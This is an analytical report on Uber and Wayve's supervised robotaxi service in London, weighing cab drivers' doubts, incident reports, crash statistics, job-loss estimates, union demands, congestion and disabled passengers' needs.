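McNamara gave Euronews the fullest account of cab drivers' doubts in *London's iconic black cabs face robot competition as Waymo begins trialling robotaxis* (de Kerchove, 2026). He described the city as "a succession of Roman roads" that grew into medieval villages and then cart tracks. He asked how a robotaxi would deal with a pedestrian crossing without lights. He also imagined a road that mapping apps show as open, but where a policeman "in a funny hat" is telling everyone to turn round.

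The argument doesn't depend on the Knowledge, the test of streets and routes that black cab drivers must pass. Uber's 45,000 other London drivers navigate by satnav without it. A closed road is a partial exception, because a driver who knows the area can immediately choose another route.

Frank O'Beirne, a black cab driver for 14 years, makes a different point in *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026). He had recently parked at a cab rank and walked two blind passengers across the street to their restaurant, which turned out to be in the basement of a casino. This is a good reason to think that some passengers need a person's help, however well the software drives.

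### Is London unusually difficult?

Wayve agrees that London's streets are difficult to drive. Kaity Fischer, its head of business development, said that London has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many "vulnerable road users" (such as pedestrians and cyclists), according to eNCA's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*. Wayve's Alex Kendall told CBS News the figure was "more than 10 times" for both.

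These figures could be totals or rates per mile of road. London has more than ten times San Francisco's population, so if they are totals, a tenfold difference would only mean that the two cities have similar numbers of pedestrians and cyclists per resident. Wayve also has a reason to stress how hard London is to drive in, because that makes its software look more impressive.

The Irish Times cited London's driving test failure rate of just over 50% as another sign that the city is hard to drive in, but the rate for Britain as a whole is about the same.

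O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*, thinks people exaggerate the contrast between London's streets and American ones. He rightly points out that downtown San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless cars, is also dense and full of pedestrians and bikes. Still, London is probably harder than most places where driverless cars now operate, and neither side really disputes this.

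### Negotiating with drivers and pedestrians

The second premise is also mostly right. Many London streets have room for only one car between the parked ones, so two drivers who meet have to settle who gives way by flashing their lights, waving or edging forward. A driver pulling out of a side street into steady traffic may also have to creep out until somebody leaves a gap. McNamara told AFP that in parts of London a self-driving car would be "sitting there until Christmas Day", because such cars tend to wait until the road is completely clear.

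Crossing the road wherever you like is legal on ordinary British streets, and McNamara calls it "a national hobby". The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, points to an extreme case he calls the Holborn problem, where hundreds of people cross the road outside Holborn Underground station all day. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, predicts that a cautiously driven car "will simply never get through the crowds".

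Human drivers get through partly because pedestrians aren't sure the driver will stop. If people learn that a robotaxi always stops, they have less reason to wait for it, so the problem could get worse as Londoners get used to the cars. Wolmar expects some people to stand in front of the cars as a prank.

But "never" is too strong. Bus drivers aren't willing to run anyone over either, yet they get through crowds by moving forward slowly and visibly enough for people to make way. Nothing obvious prevents software from learning to do the same.

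A car that accepts smaller gaps will hold up less traffic but, other things being equal, will hit more people and vehicles. Engineers therefore can't fix hesitancy just by making the software less cautious. The London Assembly's transport committee heard evidence of both "vehicle hesitancy" and "unexpected manoeuvres causing risk".

Better prediction would help with both. Saswat Panigrahi, a product director at Waymo, said at a London festival that its AI can detect the tiny movements that show a pedestrian is about to step out. A car that can do this need not slow down for everyone standing at the kerb. But pedestrians also have to be able to tell what the car will do, and they have no driver's face to look at.

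### Stuck near Tower Bridge

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, although some evidence supports it. "I just can't see it in London," Phil Farrelly, a black cab driver, told The New York Times about the technology. He said that about two weeks before the launch, he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge, where two self-driving cars were stuck facing each other on a one-lane road until the safety drivers took over.

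Wolmar had a similar experience when he cycled past a self-driving car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane, one-way road. It was apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

Neither man named the company whose cars he saw. Waymo and Wayve were both testing in London, so these may not have been the cars that Uber uses.

If the accounts are accurate, self-driving cars sometimes get stuck in London. The accounts can't show how often this happens, because people rarely tell reporters about the cars that got through. They also don't show that software is worse than people at this, since human drivers also meet on narrow streets and refuse to reverse. Neither these two incidents nor the smooth demonstration rides that journalists took are enough to prove whether software can drive in London.

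One detail of Farrelly's account matters more than the rest: both cars were self-driving. Two cautious cars may each wait for the other to move, and such meetings become much more common as fleets grow. Among *n* cars there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs:

- 15 cars: 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 pairs
- 1,500 cars: 1,500 × 1,499 ÷ 2 = 1,124,250 pairs

A hundred times as many cars on the same streets could mean about ten thousand times as many meetings between them. A company could program its own cars to coordinate which one reverses, but rival companies would have to agree on a common method.

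The safety drivers also ended the jam. A driverless car would need remote help or someone to come and move it. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get into the car and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Waymo's record particularly supports McNamara's doubts about whether the cars would heed a closed road or a policeman. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several of its robotaxis entered closed-off construction areas on highways, eNCA reported. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

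Those cases involved Waymo's software on American freeways. Wayve's system doesn't rely on a detailed map, so an out-of-date map may be less likely to cause it problems, but no published figures show whether it handles road closures better than Waymo's.

All this supports a weaker claim, that software sometimes fails to handle London's streets. That means robotaxis will sometimes block the road, but the service won't necessarily fail. The cars may also be slow. Waymo's Ethan Teicher told Euronews that he might not take one if he were in a rush, because it would keep to the speed limit and drive cautiously.

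### Incidents, and who was driving

No report has surfaced of a crash involving one of the Uber and Wayve cars between the launch and early December. OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents and hazards, dates from August, before the service opened. The service is listed because self-driving software could plausibly lead to harm, and the entry does not record an accident.

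The lack of reports is mildly reassuring at best, because minor collisions rarely make the news and no public count of the fleet's collisions has surfaced. TfL said it would "closely monitor" the cars and act immediately if they put passengers at risk.

Waymo's test cars were in two widely discussed incidents in London earlier in the year. In April, one drove through police tape in Harlesden, north-west London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing, and narrowly missed a police car. A person was driving the car manually, according to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026), although LBC called it a robotaxi.

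The second was a collision on the Old Kent Road in south London on 27 June. A Waymo car pulled out of a queue of traffic to turn right and hit a motorcyclist coming the other way. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. Waymo told O'Malley that one of its specialists had been driving manually. O'Malley understood that the software had been in control until the car stopped in the queue, when the specialist switched it off and pulled out. Before Waymo gave this account, a photograph had spread on the social network Bluesky, where many people took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous.

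O'Malley concluded that the crash was really evidence that human drivers are dangerous, but one crash can't establish that either. The driver had only just taken over from the software, so the handover may have contributed, and supervised services involve many handovers.

Both cases show that an onlooker can't tell who is driving. A person may also have been in control of the stuck car that Wolmar saw, which is a reason for caution about that incident.

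Philipp Kampshoff, a transport specialist at the consultancy McKinsey, told AFP that robotaxi companies are "just one bad accident away from getting serious pushback".

### Why 15 cars can't yield crash statistics

Crashes that injure people are rare compared with the distance cars travel, so a small fleet takes years to show whether it is safer than human drivers. Suppose that all 15 cars had been on the road every day from 3 September to 5 December, each covering 100 miles a day. This is probably generous:

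15 cars × 100 miles × 94 days = 141,000 miles

Suppose also, for illustration, that an ordinary car in London is in two injury crashes per million miles. A fleet as safe as ordinary cars would then average 0.28 injury crashes over this distance, and would have about a 75% chance of having none. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 57% chance of having none. So a clean record so far is only weak evidence that a fleet is as safe as ordinary cars rather than twice as dangerous.

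As a standard rule of thumb, if a fleet has no crashes in *N* miles, we can be about 95% confident that its true crash rate is below 3/*N* per mile. To show that their injury crash rate was below two per million miles, the cars would have to cover 1.5 million miles without one. At a combined 1,500 miles a day, that would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

Even then, the figures would measure the software and the driver together. If the software fails but the driver brakes in time to save a cyclist, the failure won't appear in the crash statistics. The statistics could also make the software look worse than it is, for example, when a person takes the wheel and hits a motorcyclist.

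### What Waymo's American record can show

Only much larger fleets can produce meaningful crash rates. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in the US, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Put another way, where people would have had 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars had 18. (O'Malley's claim that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" in robotaxis goes too far.)

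Waymo's other figures cover only serious crashes. In April the company reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles, and Panigrahi told the festival audience that its cars had 13 times fewer serious accidents. The two claims are equivalent, since 1 − 1/13 is about 92%. The 82% figure is lower because it covers all injuries, not because the cars have become less safe.

Waymo could lose much of this advantage in London and still crash less often than local human drivers. Its crash rate relative to theirs would have to rise more than fivefold before the two were equal (100 ÷ 18 ≈ 5.6).

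However, Britain has fewer than half as many road deaths per mile as the US, so its drivers set a higher standard. If London drivers also had half as many injury crashes as the Americans in Waymo's comparison, and Waymo's cars crashed as often in London as in the US, the cars would have 18 injury crashes for every 50 by London drivers, a 64% reduction. That would still prevent many injuries, but nobody knows whether the cars would crash as often in London.

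The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026), a notice for the transport committee's June hearing, gives two main objections from sceptics: comparisons with human drivers are misleading, and the cars haven't driven far enough. Whether the first objection holds depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Someone opening the Uber app in London is choosing between a Wayve car and a licensed minicab driver, who may well be safer than the average motorist.

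The second objection is out of date for injuries. The notice supports it with a Carnegie Mellon University article from November 2022, but Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to detect a difference as large as 82%. The objection is still reasonable for deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison.

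The biggest limitation of these results for judging the Uber service is that they come from Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars use lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) and routes mapped in advance, while Wayve's London cars rely on cameras and radar and need no detailed map. Waymo's record shows that a self-driving system can be much safer than human drivers in the cities where it operates, but it can't establish that for Wayve's system.

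The transport committee was sceptical even about Waymo. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the companies' safety claims. In its October report, it said it remained "unconvinced" that results from American cities would necessarily carry over to London's complex roads.

Wolmar calls the companies' claims "flimsy in the extreme" because they define safety as avoiding collisions. That is too harsh, since collisions are how cars injure most of their victims. But he is right that crash rates leave things out. The ambulance in Austin would not appear in them. He adds that people who switch from public transport to robotaxis would be at greater risk of an accident, which a comparison between cars can't show. One possible benefit is missing as well: Waymo's Ben Loewenstein told the committee that cars which always keep to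 the speed limit would have a "calming" influence on other drivers, according to Wright, in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*

### Building the evidence in stages

Siddartha Khastgir, the University of Warwick researcher, who gave evidence to the same committee, agrees that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London", but he thinks this is a reason to run supervised services. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, he welcomed the licensing of the Wayve cars and said the immediate value of this stage was the safety evidence it could generate.

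In effect, he proposes three steps. Developers would first train and test the software on data that reflects the full range of people and situations the cars will encounter. They would then run it under supervision and study how it behaves, particularly around pedestrians and cyclists. Finally, they would keep monitoring it in service and use what they learn to decide how to remove the drivers.

A dozen cars will have very few crashes, but they will pass thousands of cyclists, and engineers can measure how much room the cars leave each time. They can also examine every time a driver takes over and simulate what the software would have done if the driver hadn't. But close passes and takeovers are only indirect signs of danger, and a rare, serious failure may never turn up in such a small sample.

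The amount of evidence needed also depends on the safety standard. To get a driverless permit, a car must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, while the Mayor's Vision Zero goal is to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets by 2041. A car that only just met the permit standard would contribute little to Vision Zero except by replacing careless drivers.

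The committee said it had not yet heard enough evidence to be convinced that London should welcome driverless services. Wright (2026) reported in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that it recommended strict safety standards and comprehensive data-sharing. The most useful data would be how often Wayve's drivers take over, why, and how long the cars block a road. Wayve presumably has much of this already and could publish it without waiting for a permit.

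## Drivers' jobs: what the taxi and minicab trade said

Most of the black cab drivers who spoke to the press expect robotaxis to get stuck in London, so they have little reason to fear losing their jobs to them. The minicab drivers' unions expect the cars to work well enough to replace their members, and they also objected to the terms of the trial.

Steve McNamara, of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, called self-driving taxis "a solution looking for a problem", according to The Independent's *London black cab drivers react to news robotaxis are set to launch*. Frank O'Beirne, the driver who had walked two blind passengers to their restaurant, could not see where robotaxis would fit in. The Irish Times reported that Phil Farrelly was "not too worried" about his job after coming across the stuck cars near Tower Bridge, and that he expected the service to be "a novelty". Black cab representatives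 have told London politicians that AI would struggle to replace the Knowledge, wheelchair access and personal service, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.

### Street hails and app bookings

Part of the difference comes from how the two groups find passengers. Only black cabs may pick up people who hail them in the street. Those passengers don't open an app, so a robotaxi company has no chance to offer them a ride.

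Minicab drivers depend on bookings. When the Uber app offers a customer a Wayve car, the car replaces a minicab, so nearly every trip it makes would otherwise have gone to an Uber driver.

Black cab drivers' jobs are less secure than this suggests, though. Many drivers also take bookings through apps such as Freenow, which belongs to the American company Lyft. Wright notes that Freenow has teamed up with China's Baidu to bring robotaxis to London. Freenow, which now sends work to black cab drivers, therefore plans to offer customers an alternative to them.

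Passengers can also book by app instead of hailing a taxi in the street. In a letter to TfL, the London Assembly's transport committee wrote that app-based operators had "irreversibly changed" the trade, and that slow policymaking had led to a steep fall in the number of taxi drivers. Taxis' exclusive right to street hails did not prevent that fall. The right may not stop a service with a driverless permit from picking up street hails, because taxi law doesn't apply to such a service, but the companies preparing for London all use apps.

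Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre on self-driving vehicles at Coventry University, told the Associated Press that visitors would still want a human driver who knows the area and can answer questions. That preference probably helps black cabs more than minicabs, whose passengers are often just going home.

### What ADCU asked, and what the August licences answered

The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) represents minicab drivers who work through apps. In June, a week after Uber opened its interest list, the union demanded that TfL halt the trial, according to PHTM's *ADCU ACCUSES TFL OF ABANDONING DRIVERS* (2026). TfL had told the union that no operator had formally approached TfL. Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, ADCU's general secretary, complained that TfL was watching "on the sidelines" while Uber called the technology ready.

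She wanted to know whether the safety drivers would need private hire licences and who would be liable for an accident. The union also asked how Uber would contract and pay the drivers.

Under the August licences, every car would carry a trained private hire driver with a TfL licence, according to TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL*. Because the cars were now licensed too, this answered most of ADCU's complaint that the trial would get round London's licensing standards.

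The licences did not change liability, so the person at the wheel is legally responsible for the driving, as in any other minicab. ADCU presumably wanted a different answer, because a driver could be at fault for failing to correct the software's mistake in time. If a technical defect caused an accident, Uber or Wayve might also have to pay compensation, but the companies haven't published any agreement with their drivers about this.

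No details of the drivers' pay have become public. If Uber pays by the hour, supervising could be steadier work than ordinary minicab driving. If it pays by the trip, the driver's income depends on how often customers accept a Wayve car. The app doesn't ask those customers for a tip. ADCU feared a new way for Uber to exploit workers, but there is too little information to judge whether it was right.

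On 15 July the union urged Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, to pause the rollout and create a legally enforceable "just transition", or protection for workers who stand to lose their jobs when an industry changes, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. Ioanitescu said her members should not lose their livelihoods for the sake of "Silicon Valley technology companies". Uber and Waymo are Californian, but Wayve is British.

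### The displacement argument

The unions' fear of mass job losses rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Driverless cars will be able to do most of the trips that minicab drivers do now.
2. Companies will save the cost of a driver, so they will put large numbers of these cars on the road.
3. Most of the passengers will be people who would otherwise have taken a minicab or a black cab.
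4. Therefore tens of thousands of London drivers will lose work.

Robotaxis could take work from drivers even if McNamara is right about the streets. They could do the easy trips, on wide roads with passengers who need no help, and leave drivers with the slow and awkward ones, which pay less for the time they take.

The second step is plausible in the long run, but companies may keep the savings. The Independent reported that Waymo officials said their London fares would be in line with the market and that the company can often charge more than its competitors. At such prices, robotaxis would probably spread slowly because many people prefer a human driver.

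Estimates of how many London drivers could be displaced vary. ADCU says the city has 105,000 licensed private hire drivers. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor, said in June that there were 120,000, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. He was probably including black cab drivers, who roughly account for the difference. The Irish Times' figure of more than 120,000 covers both groups.

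Today's service barely registers against that number:

15 ÷ 120,000 = 1 in 8,000

Because each car needs a licensed driver, the service has hardly reduced demand for drivers. It may have increased demand slightly, if several people share the shifts in one car.

No company's plan for the size of a London fleet has surfaced. To show that it would not suddenly flood the city, Waymo pointed out that it had operated only 1,000 cars in San Francisco since opening fully there in 2024. But London has about 11 times as many people, so the same number of cars per resident would be 11,000. To see what that could do to drivers, suppose that:

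- nobody sits in the cars
- each car works 105 hours a week, while the average driver works 35, so one car does the work of three drivers
- half the robotaxi trips replace trips by taxi or minicab, and the rest replace other journeys or would not have happened

11,000 × 3 × ½ = 16,500 drivers' work, or about 14% of 120,000

Only the San Francisco fleet comes from a company. The hours and the share of replaced trips are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them and to the size of the fleet:

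| Driverless cars in London | Work lost if half the trips replace taxis and minicabs | Work lost if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 drivers | 45 drivers |
| 1,000 | 1,500 drivers (1%) | 3,000 drivers (2.5%) |
| 11,000 | 16,500 drivers (14%) | 33,000 drivers (28%) |
| 40,000 | 60,000 drivers (50%) | 120,000 drivers (100%) |

So "tens of thousands" is possible, but it takes a fleet far larger than anyone has announced.

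The calculation probably overstates the loss at busy times. Late on a Saturday night, a robotaxi can do only about as much work as one driver, however many hours it runs during the rest of the week. Companies might therefore keep human drivers for busy periods and leave the quiet hours to robotaxis.

Minicab drivers earn by the trip, so most would get fewer trips rather than be dismissed. Their incomes would fall by a larger percentage than their takings, because costs such as insurance and car rental stay the same. For example, a driver with weekly takings of £1,000 and fixed costs of £300 keeps £700. If takings fell by 14%, the driver would keep £560, which is 20% less. Some drivers would then quit, leaving more work for the others.

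### "We're not here to replace anyone"

Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher responded to the worry about jobs by describing Waymo as another option for people who would still use black cabs and other transport when it suited them.

Waymo could take work from drivers without meaning to. Drivers would lose fares if its passengers would otherwise have taken a cab, but not if they would have driven their own cars or stayed at home, though trips that would not otherwise have happened would add traffic. No one, including Waymo, can yet show what Londoners would do, because no driverless service has opened there.

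Uber would find that claim harder to make, since its app offers the Wayve car to people who have just asked for a minicab. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on the future of its roughly 45,000 other London drivers. The Irish Times reported that the day before the launch, Uber announced 3,300 redundancies, about a tenth of its staff, to move spending elsewhere, while putting more money into self-driving cars. The cuts affected employees, not drivers, but probably did little to reassure the unions.

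### Where the 38,000 new jobs come from

The government replies that self-driving vehicles will create work. When the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought the pilots forward in June 2025, she put the number of jobs at 38,000 (Huseyin, 2025, *AV industry could add £42bn to UK economy by 2035, says Alexander*).

The figure almost certainly comes from a forecast made around 2020, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. The Catapult is a government-backed innovation centre. Its central scenario for 2035 has a British market worth £41.7 billion, which matches the £42 billion in Huseyin's headline, and this many jobs:

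23,400 making self-driving technology + 14,600 in its supply chain = 38,000

The Catapult's economists first estimated how many vehicles with self-driving features, from private cars to lorries, people and companies would buy. They then worked out how much of the technology British firms would produce, after imports and exports, and multiplied that output by the number of workers usually needed per unit. About 80% of the direct jobs would be in software.

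The forecast therefore covers a whole industry, of which robotaxis are one part, and it explicitly leaves out any fall in demand for conventional taxis. The Catapult calls the technology jobs "net additional" only because they wouldn't replace existing jobs in car manufacturing, and it did not subtract any driving jobs lost.

The result depends heavily on how fast the market grows. The Catapult's central scenario has 23,400 direct technology jobs, compared with 8,000 in the low scenario and 53,800 in the high one. The central scenario also assumes that Britain and the rest of Europe adopt the vehicles sooner than North America. If North America pulled ahead after 2025, the direct jobs would fall to 11,400. With supply-chain jobs in the same proportion, the total would be about 18,500, less than half of Alexander's figure. The US is clearly ahead in robotaxis, so the central scenario now looks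 optimistic.

Wolmar dismissed the source as "some hapless consultancy report" and found the claim counter-intuitive, given that thousands of drivers' jobs "would surely disappear". He is too hard on the forecast, which sets out its assumptions and limits at length. His complaint fits Alexander's use of it better. The economists estimated market growth up to 2035, and nothing in their work suggests that starting the pilots a year early would create 38,000 jobs.

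Both predictions could come true. Britain could gain 38,000 jobs, mostly for software developers and other skilled workers, while London's minicab drivers lose a large part of their income. The national gain would help those drivers only if they could take the new jobs or if somebody compensated them.

### Proposals for a fair transition

GMB, a large general union that Uber has recognised since 2021, has focused on this problem. In a September notice to Uber drivers, it demanded that no self-driving vehicles enter service until its driver members had agreed to a just transition. TaxiPoint reported the demand in *GMB Union urges safeguards for 300,000 private hire drivers*, where the 300,000 are drivers across the UK. The union said neither TfL nor the Department for Transport had done anything to prepare a just transition.

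The London Assembly's transport committee took up the idea in its October report, which has a chapter on job losses and a fair transition for the taxi and minicab trade. In the foreword, Caroline Russell wrote that private hire drivers were "desperately worried for their livelihoods" and that TfL should seek a fair transition and funding for them.

GMB's regional organiser Matthew Wright welcomed this on 12 October in GMB London's press release *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*. He called for retraining and help moving drivers to other work, and urged TfL and the DfT to start planning before driverless services arrive. He did not repeat September's demand that drivers agree to the plan first. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, went further in the same release, saying London must be willing to "say no to robocabs".

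The proposals differ mainly in whether they would let the cars in at all:

| Who | Condition for driverless services | Help for drivers |
|---|---|---|
| ADCU | A pause, then independent proof that the cars are safer than professional drivers | A transition that drivers could enforce in law |
| GMB | In September, an agreement with driver members; in October, planning before deployment | Retraining and redeployment |
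| Transport committee | TfL should set demanding terms for its consent | A fair transition, with funding |

The Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association has no known equivalent, which makes sense if it expects robotaxis to fail.

GMB has a practical reason to want a plan early, because TfL will have little influence once it has consented to a driverless service. Most minicab drivers also can't count on redundancy pay under employment law, because they are not employees.

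Funding is the difficult part, though the amount need not be huge. Giving 16,500 drivers £5,000 each for retraining would cost £82.5 million. That is about 20p a trip over five years, if 11,000 robotaxis each made 20 trips a day. Replacing the drivers' lost income for even one year would cost several times as much.

The same Assembly committee warned of significant job losses in driving in 2018 and told the Mayor, TfL and the government to prepare, according to Van Fleet World's *CAV rollout could bring significant job losses for driving professions*. Eight years later, it was still asking for a plan. Khan has said that his independent taskforce on AI and jobs, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, is considering private hire drivers. He also told the Assembly that AI would not generally replace people, but called this trade "one exception".

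### Petitions, and no known strike

Opposition continued after the launch. On 17 October, Stenlund (2026), citing The Guardian, told Swedish readers in *Motstånd växer mot självkörande bilar i London* that resistance was growing among London drivers who feared for their living. No strike or street protest against the service has come to light, though a small one could have escaped notice. A strike over 15 cars would mostly cost the strikers their own fares. Black cab drivers protested against Uber's arrival in London years ago.

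The campaigns have used petitions instead. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) wants Khan and TfL to stop driverless cars altogether. Its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, warns that "100,000s of jobs" will be destroyed. That is more than the 100,000 private hire drivers the union counts in London, though it counts 300,000 across the UK. The petition's evidence that companies are preparing for a future without drivers is Uber's £10 billion commitment to driverless cars. The commitment suggests Uber expects these cars to carry many of its passengers, but it doesn't show how soon, or how many of those passengers will be in London.

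Almost 5,000 people have signed a separate petition on the campaigning site Organise. Organise's follow-up email to the Mayor, *Stop the robotaxi rollout for good*, asks him to pause new permits until TfL has published a safety and employment framework drawn up with drivers' help. Khan could do this only by getting TfL to withhold its consent. As of mid-October, no company had applied for a permit, according to Wright's article for OnLondon.

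Drivers have some reason to think pressure works. The Irish Times reported that in February New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, scaled back plans to allow robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, told the same reporters that politics could slow the rollout in London "even if the technology is ready".

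## Traffic, disabled passengers and passenger safety: what experts and London politicians objected to

Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL, thinks the debate about safety has distracted people from the possibility that robotaxis could be bad for London even if they never hit anyone. *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026) quotes him telling the London Assembly's transport committee in June that "we therefore move away from the question of whether they are useful".

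Critics feared that robotaxis would add traffic, leave disabled passengers without help and put riders at risk inside the car. These objections are mostly about large driverless fleets, not the few supervised cars Uber runs now.

### Empty cars and bus passengers

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026) lists two of the Mayor's goals that robotaxis could affect. He wants to cut traffic by 10 to 15% and, by 2041, to have people make 80% of their trips on foot, by bike or by public transport. Lewis reports that TfL's strategy director, Christina Calderato, confirmed in 2025 that self-driving cars would belong to the other 20%. So every passenger who switches from a bus to a robotaxi takes London further from the 80% goal, even if the car is electric.

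*Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) gives the fullest account of Ableman's argument about traffic. London is trying to reduce the number of cars carrying only one person, and robotaxis would add cars that drive empty between fares. Minicabs also drive around empty, but each needs a driver, while robotaxi numbers would be "unconstrained by the number of drivers". The extra cars would delay buses, which would lead more people to travel by car and slow the buses further.

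How much traffic robotaxis add depends on what their passengers would otherwise have done. Suppose, for illustration, that robotaxis and minicabs both drive 50 empty miles for every 100 miles with a passenger:

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Robotaxi miles | Car miles replaced | Change in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken a minicab | 150 | 150 | None |
| Driven their own car | 150 | 100 | 50 more miles |
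| Taken a bus or train, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 150 | 0 | 150 more miles |

A bus keeps running when one passenger leaves it, so passengers who come from buses add far more traffic than those who come from cars. If half the passengers would have taken a minicab, a fifth would have driven and the rest would not have used a car at all, the result is:

(0.5 × 0) + (0.2 × 50) + (0.3 × 150) = 55 extra miles for every 100 with a passenger

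A fleet of 11,000 would give London as many robotaxis per resident as Waymo said it had in San Francisco. At 150 miles a day each, they would drive about 600 million miles a year. About 220 million of those would be extra traffic, or about 1% of the roughly 20 billion miles that vehicles drive in London each year.

A 1% increase in traffic would not cause gridlock, but the Mayor wants to cut traffic by at least 10%. The increase would also be uneven. Ableman expects companies to send their cars to the busiest places, where the customers are, and those streets have the least room.

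Waymo and Freenow told the committee on 24 June that they aim to minimise empty miles by keeping their cars busy, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing. They have a financial reason to do so, since an empty mile costs money and earns nothing. But a company that promises short waits needs spare cars close to its customers, and in central London it may be cheaper to keep a car moving than to park it. Busy cars could also still take passengers who would otherwise have travelled by bus.

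Calderato had a better reply, that shared fleets could let people give up their own cars. On the assumptions above, a household that did so would add no traffic if it then travelled a third fewer miles by car. That seems achievable, because people tend to think harder about trips when they pay for each one. But she added that the shift to shared fleets had to happen "in the right way", without simply putting more vehicles on the road.

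The Mayor's transport strategy also mentions that self-driving cars could use road space more efficiently, for example by setting off together at junctions. When the committee looked into this in 2018, it found a consensus that such benefits would require a very high number of self-driving cars.

Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, told the committee about numerous problems with driverless cars there. According to Wolmar, the most noticeable was an increase in congestion, much of it caused by over-cautious cars stopping in the road. Wolmar gives no figures for the size of the increase or how much of it came from robotaxis.

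In its October report, the committee recommended requiring companies to monitor their empty miles, according to Wright. To work out the effect on traffic, TfL would also have to ask passengers how they would have travelled otherwise.

### The Oslo model

Ableman recommended that London copy Oslo's approach to self-driving vehicles rather than reject them. In Oslo, where trials began in 2019, the vehicles serve the areas with the worst public transport and take people to rail and bus hubs. They carry the livery of Ruter, the city's public transport body, so passengers can see they are part of the same network as the buses.

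TfL would decide where such vehicles would be useful and hire companies to run them, much as it already hires private companies to run bus routes. Ableman thought this could be "transformative for outer London".

A short ride to a station can reduce traffic even if the vehicle goes back empty. Say someone who now drives 12 miles to work takes a self-driving car two miles to the station instead:

2 miles with the passenger + 2 miles back empty = 4 miles, in place of 12

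If the same person used to walk or take a bus to the station, the ride adds four miles. The model therefore depends on choosing places where people already drive, which is why its supporters talk about the suburbs. Keith Prince, who represents Havering and Redbridge on the Assembly, suggested trials there because residents struggle to get from one suburb to another. The London Cycling Campaign feared that robotaxis would increase congestion, but it also thought shared shuttles could work in outer London.

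Caroline Russell has also warmed to the Oslo approach. In *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*, she told the government in 2025 that supporting self-driving vehicles "simply bakes in priority for motor vehicles", an objection that also applies to Oslo's vehicles. But in June she called the Oslo approach a potential "huge opportunity" for outer London and a cheaper alternative to owning a car, PHTM reported.

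The main difficulty is money, because places with poor public transport tend to have few passengers at any one time and Ableman himself said the technology was still very expensive. TfL would probably have to subsidise the rides, whereas Uber and Waymo are offering to put cars on the road at their own expense. Ableman also said that Oslo had achieved Vision Zero in some years, but a small trial of self-driving vehicles can't have contributed much to that.

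Ableman said "we have more time than we think", because companies can't afford to put large numbers of robotaxis on London's streets until the technology becomes much cheaper. He wanted clear rules in place before then.

The committee agreed with his general approach. Its report argued that London should start by "looking at the transport problems it is trying to solve", and only then consider how the technology could help. On 3 December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to research a public transport-led model, largely repeating the October report's request that TfL start research into wider uses.

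### Disabled passengers without a driver

Every black cab has a ramp and enough room for a passenger to stay in a wheelchair, and the driver has a legal duty to help. Uber's Ford Mustang Mach-E is an ordinary car, so a wheelchair user has to move to a seat and somebody has to put the chair in the boot. According to the London Assembly, Russell pointed out in the foreword to the October report that the cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible and that companies propose to run them without a driver to help people in.

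Most minicabs can't carry someone in a wheelchair either, so the current service doesn't leave wheelchair users worse off. For disabled passengers who can use an ordinary car, the concern is losing the driver. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, said many disabled passengers rely on drivers to help them find the car, carry luggage or use a ramp (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). She feared that this help would disappear from taxis as it has from trains, where operators cut staff to save money.

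But Gaunt also saw a benefit. Some drivers illegally refuse to carry guide dogs and leave the passenger stranded. A driverless taxi would remove that risk, and she called this "an exciting prospect". Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University in Indiana, was less sure that it would, because a company would still have to guarantee that its cars accept guide dogs.

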